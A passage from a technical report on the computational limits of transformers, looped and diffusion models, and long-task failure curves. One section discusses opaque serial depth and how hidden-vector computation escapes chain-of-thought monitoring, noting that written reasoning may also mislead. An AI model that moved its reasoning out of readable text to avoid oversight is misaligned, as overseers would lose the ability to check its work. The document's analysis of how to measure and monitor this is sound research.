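That simulation assumes the model always writes its most likely token. In practice, models usually sample their tokens, and a chain of thought can use the randomness. Suppose the task is to estimate how many settings of n variables satisfy a formula such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)". Trying all 2ⁿ settings takes too long, but a model can write down a well-chosen random sample, check each setting, and estimate the total from the results. A looped model samples only when it produces an output token, so its computation before that is deterministic.

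Xu and Sato proved that written, sampled chains can solve some approximate counting and sampling problems that latent reasoning cannot, even when both are allowed polynomially many steps. The proof assumes that efficient randomised approximation is more powerful than efficient deterministic approximation. This is doubtful, because many complexity theorists expect every efficient randomised algorithm to have an efficient deterministic counterpart. If that is true of approximate counting, the advantage disappears. Developers could also give a looped model random numbers as part of its input.

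The difference appeared in trained networks. When generating random valid colourings of a graph, the networks that wrote out their steps covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped networks repeatedly produced a smaller set of them.

### Padding adds width but no depth

London and Kanade (2025) showed in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens and log n bits of precision can solve every problem in TC0 and none outside it. With constant precision, the same holds for AC0.

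In their construction, each blank token stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies the gates' values onto the wires, and the next combines those values at the following gates, so two transformer layers compute one layer of the circuit. More tokens make room for a larger circuit, but a deeper circuit needs more layers. London and Kanade also proved that, at constant precision, for any number of layers, some deeper transformer solves problems that the shallower one cannot solve with any polynomial amount of padding.

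Whether padding helps in practice seems to depend on training. London and Kanade's two-layer networks learned parity with blank tokens but apparently could not without them. London and Kanade also cite an experiment in which models pretrained with up to 50 pause tokens improved on mathematics and commonsense questions. By contrast, the Qwen3 models that He and colleagues tested almost always failed the A5 problem when filler replaced their reasoning.

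Padding and looping can also work together, as in the route-finding procedure described earlier.

### Refining a draft by diffusion

A diffusion model starts from random noise and improves it over T serial steps, each time running the same network (the backbone) on the draft from the step before. Liu and colleagues proved that if the backbone is in TC0 and the model solves a problem with high probability, then the problem is also in TC0, even if the model takes infinitely many steps.

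The proof relies on an earlier convergence theorem for diffusion, which shows that after T steps the model's output distribution is within about d/T of the true distribution. Here d is the output's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe it. If the answer is a single token, d does not grow with the input. So if infinitely many steps would give the right answer 90% of the time, some fixed number of steps, the same for every input length, gives it at least 80% of the time. A stack of a fixed number of shallow circuits is still a shallow circuit. Repeating the process and taking a vote can then remove the remaining errors and the randomness, as in the proof about voting over short chains.

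A more intuitive argument leads to the same conclusion. The backbone is trained to predict the clean output from a noisy version of it. At the first step the draft is pure noise, so the backbone can use only the question. If the question has one right answer, the best possible prediction is already that answer, which leaves nothing for the later steps to compute.

Liu and colleagues name two cases that the theorem does not cover. The first is an output whose intrinsic dimension grows, such as a long passage of reasoning. The second is a backbone that is still inaccurate after training or was trained for a different objective. A backbone that makes a rough guess and actually improves it later would be an example of the second case. Liu and colleagues also cite signs that the steps add little in practice. In one study, image quality stopped improving at about 300 steps, and in another, a language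 model did about equally well with 32 steps and with 1,024.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model released in 2026, falls outside the theorem. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model refines a block of 256 tokens at a time and adds each finished block to the prompt before starting the next. It can therefore write out a long chain of thought, and its serial computation grows with the number of blocks. Each block takes at most 48 refinement steps, and usually 12 to 16.

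### What trained looped models gain

In the theorems, the number of loops grows with the input, but developers often fix it in advance. A model that always runs its layers twice is a transformer of twice the depth that uses each set of weights twice, so it stays inside TC0.

*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares looping with additional layers in very small language models.

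| Network | Loss (lower is better) | Training speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks, run once | 3.112 | 131,500 |
| 3 blocks, run twice | 3.055 | 86,100 |
| 6 different blocks, run once | 2.951 | 88,900 |

The second run slowed training about as much as three new blocks did and gave about a third of their benefit, but it needed no additional weights. Running the looped network more times than in training raised the loss to 3.288 with three runs and 4.970 with six, so an operator could not make this network handle harder inputs just by adding loops.

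*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that two or four loops also improved predictions in larger models, with 1 billion parameters. Repeating the whole stack of layers worked best, but repeating only the middle layers used less compute.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, describes several larger systems.

| System | Parameters | Layers repeated | Number of loops |
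|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent-depth model (2025) | 3.5 billion | 4 of 8 | Chosen at run time, for example 8, 32 or 64 |
| Ouro-Thinking, from ByteDance | 2.6 billion | All 48 | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | All 22 | 2 |
| SMELT (2026) | Up to 54 billion | The middle half | 2 |

The recurrent-depth model was trained on 800 billion tokens, with the number of loops varied at random so that it would work with different amounts of computation. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense, levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores in school mathematics and programming improved with more. Eight loops amount to 36 layers, and a school mathematics problem seldom needs more than about eight operations, so the later gains in mathematics probably don't come from serial depth alone.

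The Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin trained Nanbeige4.2-3B on 28 trillion tokens. The model runs every layer twice, which doubles its training compute to about 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), more than two passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Training with loops from the start worked better than converting a finished transformer.

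The base model scored 92.7 on school mathematics, compared with 85.9 for its unlooped predecessor. Its score on MMLU-Pro, which relies on knowledge, also rose, from 47.6 to 63.8, although Raschka describes experiments in which looping barely changed the amount of stored knowledge. The new model also had more and better training data, which probably explains much of its improvement.

Looping saves memory on weights, but not on the data that attention stores for earlier tokens, because each pass needs its own copy. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that reusing the layers effectively doubled peak attention memory. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one copy between the two passes, but this made the model worse.

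SMELT is the fairest test of training compute, because its looped and ordinary models had about the same compute per token, number of parameters and attention memory. Looping reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by an estimated 6.8% to 18%. Kahn's 2026 *Fortune* article, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, mentions savings of 50% to 90% but does not name the studies behind that figure.

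### Do the leading laboratories use looping?

Kahn's article followed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had looped part of the network in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI has not formally confirmed this, but Kahn writes that its researchers responded to the report by saying the company had limited its use of looping, which comes close to a confirmation. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping.

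OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". This would fit either a stack of layers run twice or a larger number of ordinary layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, which may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Either way, the increase is a constant factor. If Astra otherwise uses standard transformer layers, the TC0 limit still applies to each token it writes.

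### Which tasks looping should help

Most calculations can be drawn as a graph of operations, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. In Xu and Sato's constructions, the number of written steps grows with the total number of operations, while the number of loops grows only with the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. Dividing the total by that length gives the average number of operations that can run at once. Looping should save the most steps on tasks where this average is high.

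| Task | Written steps | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Composing 1,024 permutations | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| One cell of Rule 110 after 1,000 updates | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 logic gates, each using the one before it and other earlier results | About 1,000 | Up to about 1,000 |

These figures count one operation per written step and leave out constant factors. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, but looping still saves many steps because one loop can update a whole row of cells. However, the number of loops has to grow in proportion to the number of updates. If TC and P differ, (log n)^k loops are not enough for a P-complete task, for any fixed k. For the logic gates, looping may save no steps, and it takes more arithmetic because each loop processes the whole input again.

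The effect of doubling the number of loops therefore depends heavily on the task. Going from 8 to 16 loops raises the number of permutations a model can combine in pairs from 256 to 65,536, but only doubles the number of Rule 110 updates it can follow. A model with twice the depth of an earlier model might handle far longer shell games without writing anything down, but improve only slightly at predicting colliding billiard balls.

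This forecast assumes that training finds the parallel method and that the network can run more loops than it needed in training. The recurrent-depth model would be good for testing it, because users can choose the number of loops. For one task of each kind, they could measure the longest input the model handles in one pass at 8, 16, 32 and 64 loops.

### Measuring depth that leaves no text

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose comparing all these designs by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that a person can read. To estimate it, they rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers each. Adding 4,096 numbers, for example, takes 12 steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs. For Google's Gemma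 3 models, they calculate upper limits between 4,490 and 11,662.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17).

For a model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 32 × 82 = 2,624. A chain of thought does not increase the figure, because people can read every token. Running the whole stack twice raises it to about 5,200, and 1,000 steps of hidden-state feedback raise it to about 2.6 million. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a figure above 17,000. A small fixed number of loops stays within the range of existing models, but a long latent chain is far outside it.

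The calculated depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 for DiffusionGemma at 48 refinement steps, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. Between steps, however, DiffusionGemma passes on only its draft and, for each position, an average of token vectors weighted by their probability. Restricting that average to the eight most likely tokens did not lower benchmark scores. If people can read those eight tokens, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Sheffield and colleagues do not accept mixtures of tokens as readable text, so the higher figure would presumably stand under their definition.

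People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought cannot see serial work that moves from written tokens into hidden vectors. Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They consider greater depth a possible cause but say the cause is unclear. Raschka thinks shorter chains of thought may explain the change, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, despite its much greater nominal depth. Low opaque depth limits how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing, but the text it writes may still be misleading.

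## Which failures to expect as tasks get longer

Almost any system fails once a task is long enough, so a useful forecast also has to identify the cause of failure. The cause determines whether more layers, more tokens, longer training examples or better error checking would help. Each cause has its own curve of accuracy against task length, but the curves can look alike. The surest way to identify the cause is to change one of these factors and see whether the curve moves.

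### Running out of layers, tokens or memory

Suppose a transformer must give the product of n random A5 permutations without writing down intermediate results. If its layers can combine at most m permutations, it is always right up to length m and guesses beyond that, so accuracy drops from 100% to 1/60. In real networks the drop is less sudden, but it should still end at the guessing rate. Adding layers should move the drop to longer inputs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's networks, each extra layer added about 15% to the length they could handle. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result, in which tracking an entity through n changes took about log n layers, both in theory and in experiments. Writing out the running product removes this limit on length.

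A drop in accuracy on short tasks does not prove that limited depth is the cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of those words. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With one, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. A shallow circuit can add a list of numbers of any length, and these models have dozens of layers, so the TC0 theorem does not explain the failure without a chain of thought. The models that failed had presumably never learned a parallel method.

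When a token limit causes the failure, raising the limit lets the model handle longer tasks before it fails. Doubling the limit doubles the task length a model can handle if the chain of thought grows linearly, but adds only 41% if it grows as n². For the Towers of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, doubling the limit adds one disk. The word-limit tests on GPT-5.2 fit this pattern at the few sizes tested. These failures are easy to recognise because the answers stop partway instead of ending in a wrong result.

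*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) illustrates why unfinished answers need a separate count. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased the puzzles it solved from 1 to 81 out of 300 (27%). At the highest setting, however, 35% of requests failed before the model returned anything. When the model did return an answer, it was correct about 42% of the time.

Recurrent layers have a state of fixed size, so their recall gets worse as they have to store more. Suppose the state holds C bits, and the model reads n random bits before a question asks for one of them. If the model is right with probability p (at least one half) whichever bit the question asks for, information theory requires

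C ≥ n(1 − h(p)), where h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

The best possible accuracy is 100% until the state is full, then falls to about 89% when the input has twice as many bits as the state, 79% at four times and 68% at ten times. This decline is much gentler than the one a depth limit produces. The decline depends on how much the model has to store, not on how many updates it performs. It should disappear if the question comes before the list, since the model then needs to keep only one bit.

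If the model has to reproduce the whole list, the same limit makes accuracy fall sharply once the list has more bits than the state. A state of C bits can distinguish only 2^C of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit lists. When the list is ten bits longer than the state, the model can reproduce at most about one list in 1,000 correctly.

### Which outputs a prompt can produce

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026, ICML) applies this kind of counting to prompts. The paper calls a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always picks its most likely next token. An inaccessible sequence has at most a 50% chance of appearing when the model samples its tokens instead.

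Their prompts can be any vectors, including ones that match no real token. Suppose a prompt has m vectors of d numbers each, no number is larger than r in size, and the model cannot distinguish differences smaller than ε. Then there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ sequences of length n. Some sequences must therefore be inaccessible once

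n > m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

The theory predicts a sharp break at a length proportional to the prompt's length, because each additional token beyond that point divides the upper limit on the accessible share by V.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of several open models with up to 3 billion parameters and optimised prompts of one to five vectors to make the models reproduce chosen texts. The success rate stayed high until the texts reached a certain length, then dropped sharply. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors (R² = 0.999 for natural text). The formula predicted the length itself less well. Its simplest version gave limits 8 to 20 times too high, and a version that used measurements of each model's vectors was still 5 to 11 times too high.

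This result applies directly to systems that compress a long context into a few vectors. It has little bearing on ordinary copying, because the prompt already contains the text to be copied. The prompt is therefore at least as long as the output, so the counting argument does not rule out any output.

Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit for prompts of any length, using a stronger assumption about precision. They illustrated it by training models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then testing longer ones. Accuracy was near 100% on short strings and fell abruptly past a length that differed between models. But the limit contains the factor (1 + 4r/ε)^d. With vectors of 900 numbers (d = 900), this factor exceeds 10²⁷⁰ even if 1 + 4r/ε is only 2. A limit that large cannot explain a failure inside a normal context window. The more likely cause is that training stopped at 50 tokens.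 Repeating the experiment with training strings of up to 100 tokens would show whether the drop in accuracy moves.

### Training on short examples

For every problem in P, there is a transformer that can solve it with enough reasoning tokens. But training still has to find weights that work on inputs longer than those in the training data. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting symbols and comparing the counts, to study when this is possible. In an idealised model of training, a transformer that learns a task on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones if the task has a C-RASP program. In earlier experiments, transformers tended to fail on longer inputs when the task had no such program.

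Kraus and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no problem is in TC0 if a C-RASP program can write its chain of thought using a fixed set of tokens. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer can represent a chain that solves the A5 problem at every length, but this kind of training cannot be relied on to find one from short examples. The theorem shows only that some rule for choosing test lengths leads to failure again and again as the training length grows. It does not give the length at which a particular model fails, so a model trained at length 30 could still work at 60.

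The trouble comes from having to find an arbitrary position in the text and the latest of several values recorded for the same item. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving each position a unique label, called a signpost. They solve the second by having the chain record changes instead of values. If x starts at 0 and the chain records every change, x is now 1 exactly when it has changed from 0 to 1 once more than from 1 to 0. The model can therefore find the current value by counting changes, without finding the last entry.

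If the supply of labels grows with the input, such chains can simulate any Turing machine and still generalise in the idealised model. A real model has a limited context window, so a finite set of labels is enough.

Kraus and colleagues then trained six-layer transformers on inputs up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. On parity, an ordinary chain failed on the longer inputs, while a chain that recorded changes worked up to 60. On permutations of five objects, signposts extended the working length to about 50, and recording changes as well extended it further. These figures come from the best three runs of each type. Signposts also helped when they only prompted Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to use them, and generally helped more on longer inputs.

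Other studies also find failures soon after the training length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tested transformers on modular arithmetic at twice their longest training length, and they did almost no better than guessing, with or without a chain of thought. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Success depended more on puzzle type than on model size. A forecaster therefore needs to know the length of the longest training examples, which developers of commercial models rarely publish.

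### Small errors that add up

A model can also fail on a long task that it can represent and has learned, because it occasionally makes a mistake. This is a failure of reliability, not expressivity. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, all T steps succeed with probability p^T, which is about 37% for p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

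T = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows tasks ten times as long. A small improvement on short tasks can therefore mean a large one on long tasks.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps fail independently and that one error ruins the run. Self-checking relaxes the last assumption. If a model finds and repairs 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and success over 10,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The gain is smaller if the misunderstanding that caused an error also keeps the model from detecting it.

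Checking every step can let a system complete much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by having agents vote on every move. Suppose each vote is wrong once in 1,000 times, independently of the others. A single agent would have almost no chance of finishing without an error. If the first move to receive three votes wins, an error requires at least three wrong votes out of five. That happens about once in 100 million moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. In the actual run, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, a sign that errors were not fully independent.

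Differences in difficulty between tasks also change how success falls with task length. If half the tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and half have 0.01%, average success is 68% at 100 steps and 45% at 1,000. A forecaster who applied the average error rate to every task would expect 60% and 0.6%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because success on long tasks fell more slowly than it predicted. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can also produce this slower fall. The slower fall therefore does not show that agents make fewer errors later in a task.

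Accumulated errors can also produce a cliff. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors add up over the context. The model picks a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that roughly counts the plausible wrong tokens. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it simplifies to

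accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this curve with those for a constant error rate and for a hard limit, such as too few layers. Lengths are relative to the length at which accuracy is 50% or, for the hard limit, the length at which the break occurs.

| Relative length | Constant error rate | Accumulated noise, q = 2 | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| ½ | 71% | 94% | 100% |
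| 1 | 50% | 50% | Break |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | Guessing |
| 4 | 6% | 4% | Guessing |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted nearly all the results well, whereas assuming a constant error rate per output token did not. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. The formula fitted again when the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. A long plateau in accuracy followed by a steep fall is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached a limit of its architecture.

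The looped transformer in *The Lagrangian Brain* shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of failure. On 40-symbol inputs, the network tracked at most 14.4% of strings correctly with five loops and 68.2% with one loop per symbol, so more depth helped. At 1,000 symbols it tracked none, even with 1,000 loops. Training on short strings could explain this, and so could accumulated errors. If the error rate per symbol were constant, 68.2% accuracy at 40 symbols would fall to less than 0.01% at 1,000.

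### Long runs in language models

Sinha and colleagues also ran their word-sum task over many turns, with one new word per turn and no reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. By turn 15, however, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had every total right in less than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, its chance of a flawless run would not have fallen to half until turn 69.

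The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but also got worse as errors increased. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

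Self-conditioning cannot reduce the share of flawless runs, because a flawless run has no errors in its history. It matters when a task allows recovery, since a model becomes less likely to recover after making an error.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model with reasoning on could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate per step were constant and errors were independent, these lengths would imply one error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5, 1,900 for Claude and 540 for Gemini.

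*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) examines how success rates vary with task length for nine older models on four tasks. Of three simple curves, the one assuming a constant error rate fit best in 28 of the 36 model-task combinations. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly as tasks got longer. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain using a tool that revealed one link per call. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links and 13% with 16. At a constant error rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so the model would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links.

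Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divided command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, their overall pass rates were 47% and 16%. This shows how a modest gap grows, but it does not test whether the error rate is constant, because the average is a geometric mean and raising it to the sixth power gives the overall pass rate by definition.

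*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each event triggers the next. On one task, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps, while GPT-6 Astra's fell more gradually, to about a fifth of its short-task score at 13 steps. When the models worked through coding tools, Fable 5.1's score declined more gradually and Astra's held up best of all. The tools changed how performance declined without changing the architecture, so the original declines were probably not caused by a limit on what the networks can represent.

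*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that agents fail faster than a constant error rate predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved 22%. The average across all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% that a constant rate predicts. Forecasters should consider what caused each model's curve before averaging the curves.

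### The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* reported that reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at seven or eight disks, which some readers took as a limit on reasoning. Much of the drop looks sudden because accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With an error rate of 1% per move, a model would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. The models' first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten, which roughly fits error rates of 1% to 3% per move.

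Critics proposed other explanations. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the number of moves does not measure difficulty, because each move follows from a simple rule. In its preliminary test, when asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. This shows the models knew the method, but the computer running the program would make the moves, so the test does not measure how reliably a model can carry them out.

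Token limits could also cause failures, especially on large puzzles. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut short, so the budget was not the main problem at those sizes.

Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks at ten and varied how many moves they requested, asking only for the first c moves. They also gave the models an explicit rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, following their error formula. Because the models needed no planning, accumulated errors are the best explanation for the collapse in this version.

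Some models write fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles, which accumulated errors do not readily explain. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* offers a partial explanation for its own version of the experiment, in which models solved the puzzle in stages. A run that failed at an early stage ended there, so its total token count stayed low.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Predicted curve | What should shift it |
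|---|---|---|
| Too few layers, no chain of thought | High accuracy, then a fall to guessing at a length set by the number of layers | More layers move the break; writing out the steps removes it |
| Too small a token budget | High accuracy, then unfinished answers | A larger budget |
| Full recurrent state | Gradual decline as the model has to store more | A larger state, an attention layer, or the question before the list |
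| Short training examples | A break soon after the longest training length | Longer training examples, or a chain format that extends to longer inputs |
| Constant error rate | Doubling the length squares the success rate | Checking or voting at each step |
| Noise that grows with the context | A plateau, then a steep fall | Less irrelevant text, or labels that make the relevant tokens easier to find |

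Researchers have used different forms of labels to address each of the two causes of failure. Kraus and colleagues used them to extend chains past the training length. Raju and Netrapalli used them to reduce noise by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, which marked each digit's place. With these markers, Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Because labels can help with either cause, we cannot tell from an improvement which one was responsible for the failures.

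Raju and Netrapalli's accuracy curve for nested linear maps is a good one to diagnose because Zhao later studied the same task step by step. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in a and adds the next entry in b. All three of the models Raju and Netrapalli tested had high accuracy on short lists, which then fell steeply as the lists got longer.

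Zhao gave Qwen3-8B 100 such problems with reasoning on and ran each one eight times at each length. Too little depth is unlikely to explain the failures, since the model wrote well over 100 tokens for each simple step. The token limit doesn't explain them either, because at most two of 800 runs in any condition reached it.

In the first experiment, the model's chance of getting all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been with a constant error rate, which would make it the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The later steps were no harder in themselves. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate problem, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rates were about the same as on the first 24 steps of a short problem.

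The model was less accurate on the same steps when the whole problem was longer. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the problem ended there, but in 72% when it continued to step 48. Zhao then varied the length of the lists and the number of requested results separately. Doubling the lists while still asking for 24 results lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 from the same long lists lowered it by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance.

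Noise that grows with the context fits these results best. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, but they gave the model twice as many similar numbers to choose from. They also made the model write 42% more, so Zhao could not determine whether the errors came from looking up numbers in a longer list or from longer reasoning. Short training examples could also explain the errors, since the experiment did not vary the training data.

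Mittal reached a different conclusion on other tasks, attributing failures to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. Keeping only the recent part of a conversation made accuracy fall faster, but this also removed some of the model's earlier work, so the test did not isolate the effect of length.

A single model can also fail for several reasons. Zhao repeated the experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at lengths 48 and 96, and accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer problem. Longer lists accounted for about half of this drop, and requesting more results accounted for another 11.4 points. In the longer problem, 69 of 800 runs gave no readable answer, and 21 of those had hit the token limit. Counting all 69 as correct on the first 48 steps would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

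The diagnosis leads to a testable forecast for Qwen3-8B. In the first experiment, the model completed all 48 steps in at most 22% of runs. If the problem were split into two separate 24-step problems, each with only its own part of the lists, and the model solved each one 87% of the time, it should solve both about 76% of the time. A larger token budget should make almost no difference.

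## Combining growth rates with trends to date a forecast

Theorems about problem size relate the size of a problem to the computation needed to solve it, and that relation doesn't change over time. To date a forecast, we also need to know how quickly the available computation is growing.

### The doubling rule

Suppose a problem of size n costs c × n^k to solve, and the affordable budget, now B, doubles every d months. After t months the budget is B × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to the cost and solving for n gives the largest affordable problem:

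n(t) = (B/c)^(1/k) × 2^(t/(kd))

The solvable size therefore doubles every k × d months, and getting from size n₀ to size n₁ takes k × d × log2(n₁/n₀) months. If the cost is c × 2^n instead, the same step gives

n(t) = log2(B/c) + t/d

so each doubling of the budget adds only one unit of size.

Expressivity theory can supply k, or at least limits on it. A lower bound on chain length gives an earliest date, provided the bound's assumptions about attention hold for real models. If models learn a construction in training, it gives a latest date. The other three numbers have to be measured.

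The value of k also depends on who is paying. For a customer who pays a flat price per token, k is 1 if the chain grows linearly. For the company that runs the model, k is higher because it pays for operations, which attention makes grow faster than the token count. In the earlier example with 85 tokens per item, going from 1,000 to 10,000 items multiplied the operations by about 62, which gives a k of 1.8.

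### How fast the budget grows

A customer's token budget per answer is the money available for that answer divided by the price per token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold fall over 23 months means a dollar buys twice as many tokens about every seven months. Prices fell at very different rates on different tasks, and applying the figure to 2027 assumes the fall has continued.

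Trends in total spending are a poor guide to spending per answer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but those totals include training and serving a growing number of users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, but that measure has the same drawback.

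The value of an answer also limits the budget for producing it. METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human labour is better value. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a job on which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A customer would have had no reason to keep doubling the budget for these models, though METR tested older models and newer ones may do better.

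The simplest assumption is therefore that customers keep spending the same amount per answer while prices fall, which makes d about seven months.

### Three tasks on the same budget

Suppose a customer can now afford 2,000 tokens per answer, and each step of a task takes ten tokens. The customer can afford 200 steps today, about 2,150 in two years and 76,000 in five.

| Task | Steps needed | Size now | In two years | In five years | Time to reach ten times the size |
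|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a list of n items | n | 200 items | 2,150 items | 76,000 items | About 2 years |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method | n² | 14 digits | 46 digits | 275 digits | About 4 years |
| Listing the moves for the Towers of Hanoi with n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 disks | 11 disks | 16 disks | About 36 years |

The same fall in prices looks like rapid progress on the first task and near-stagnation on the third.

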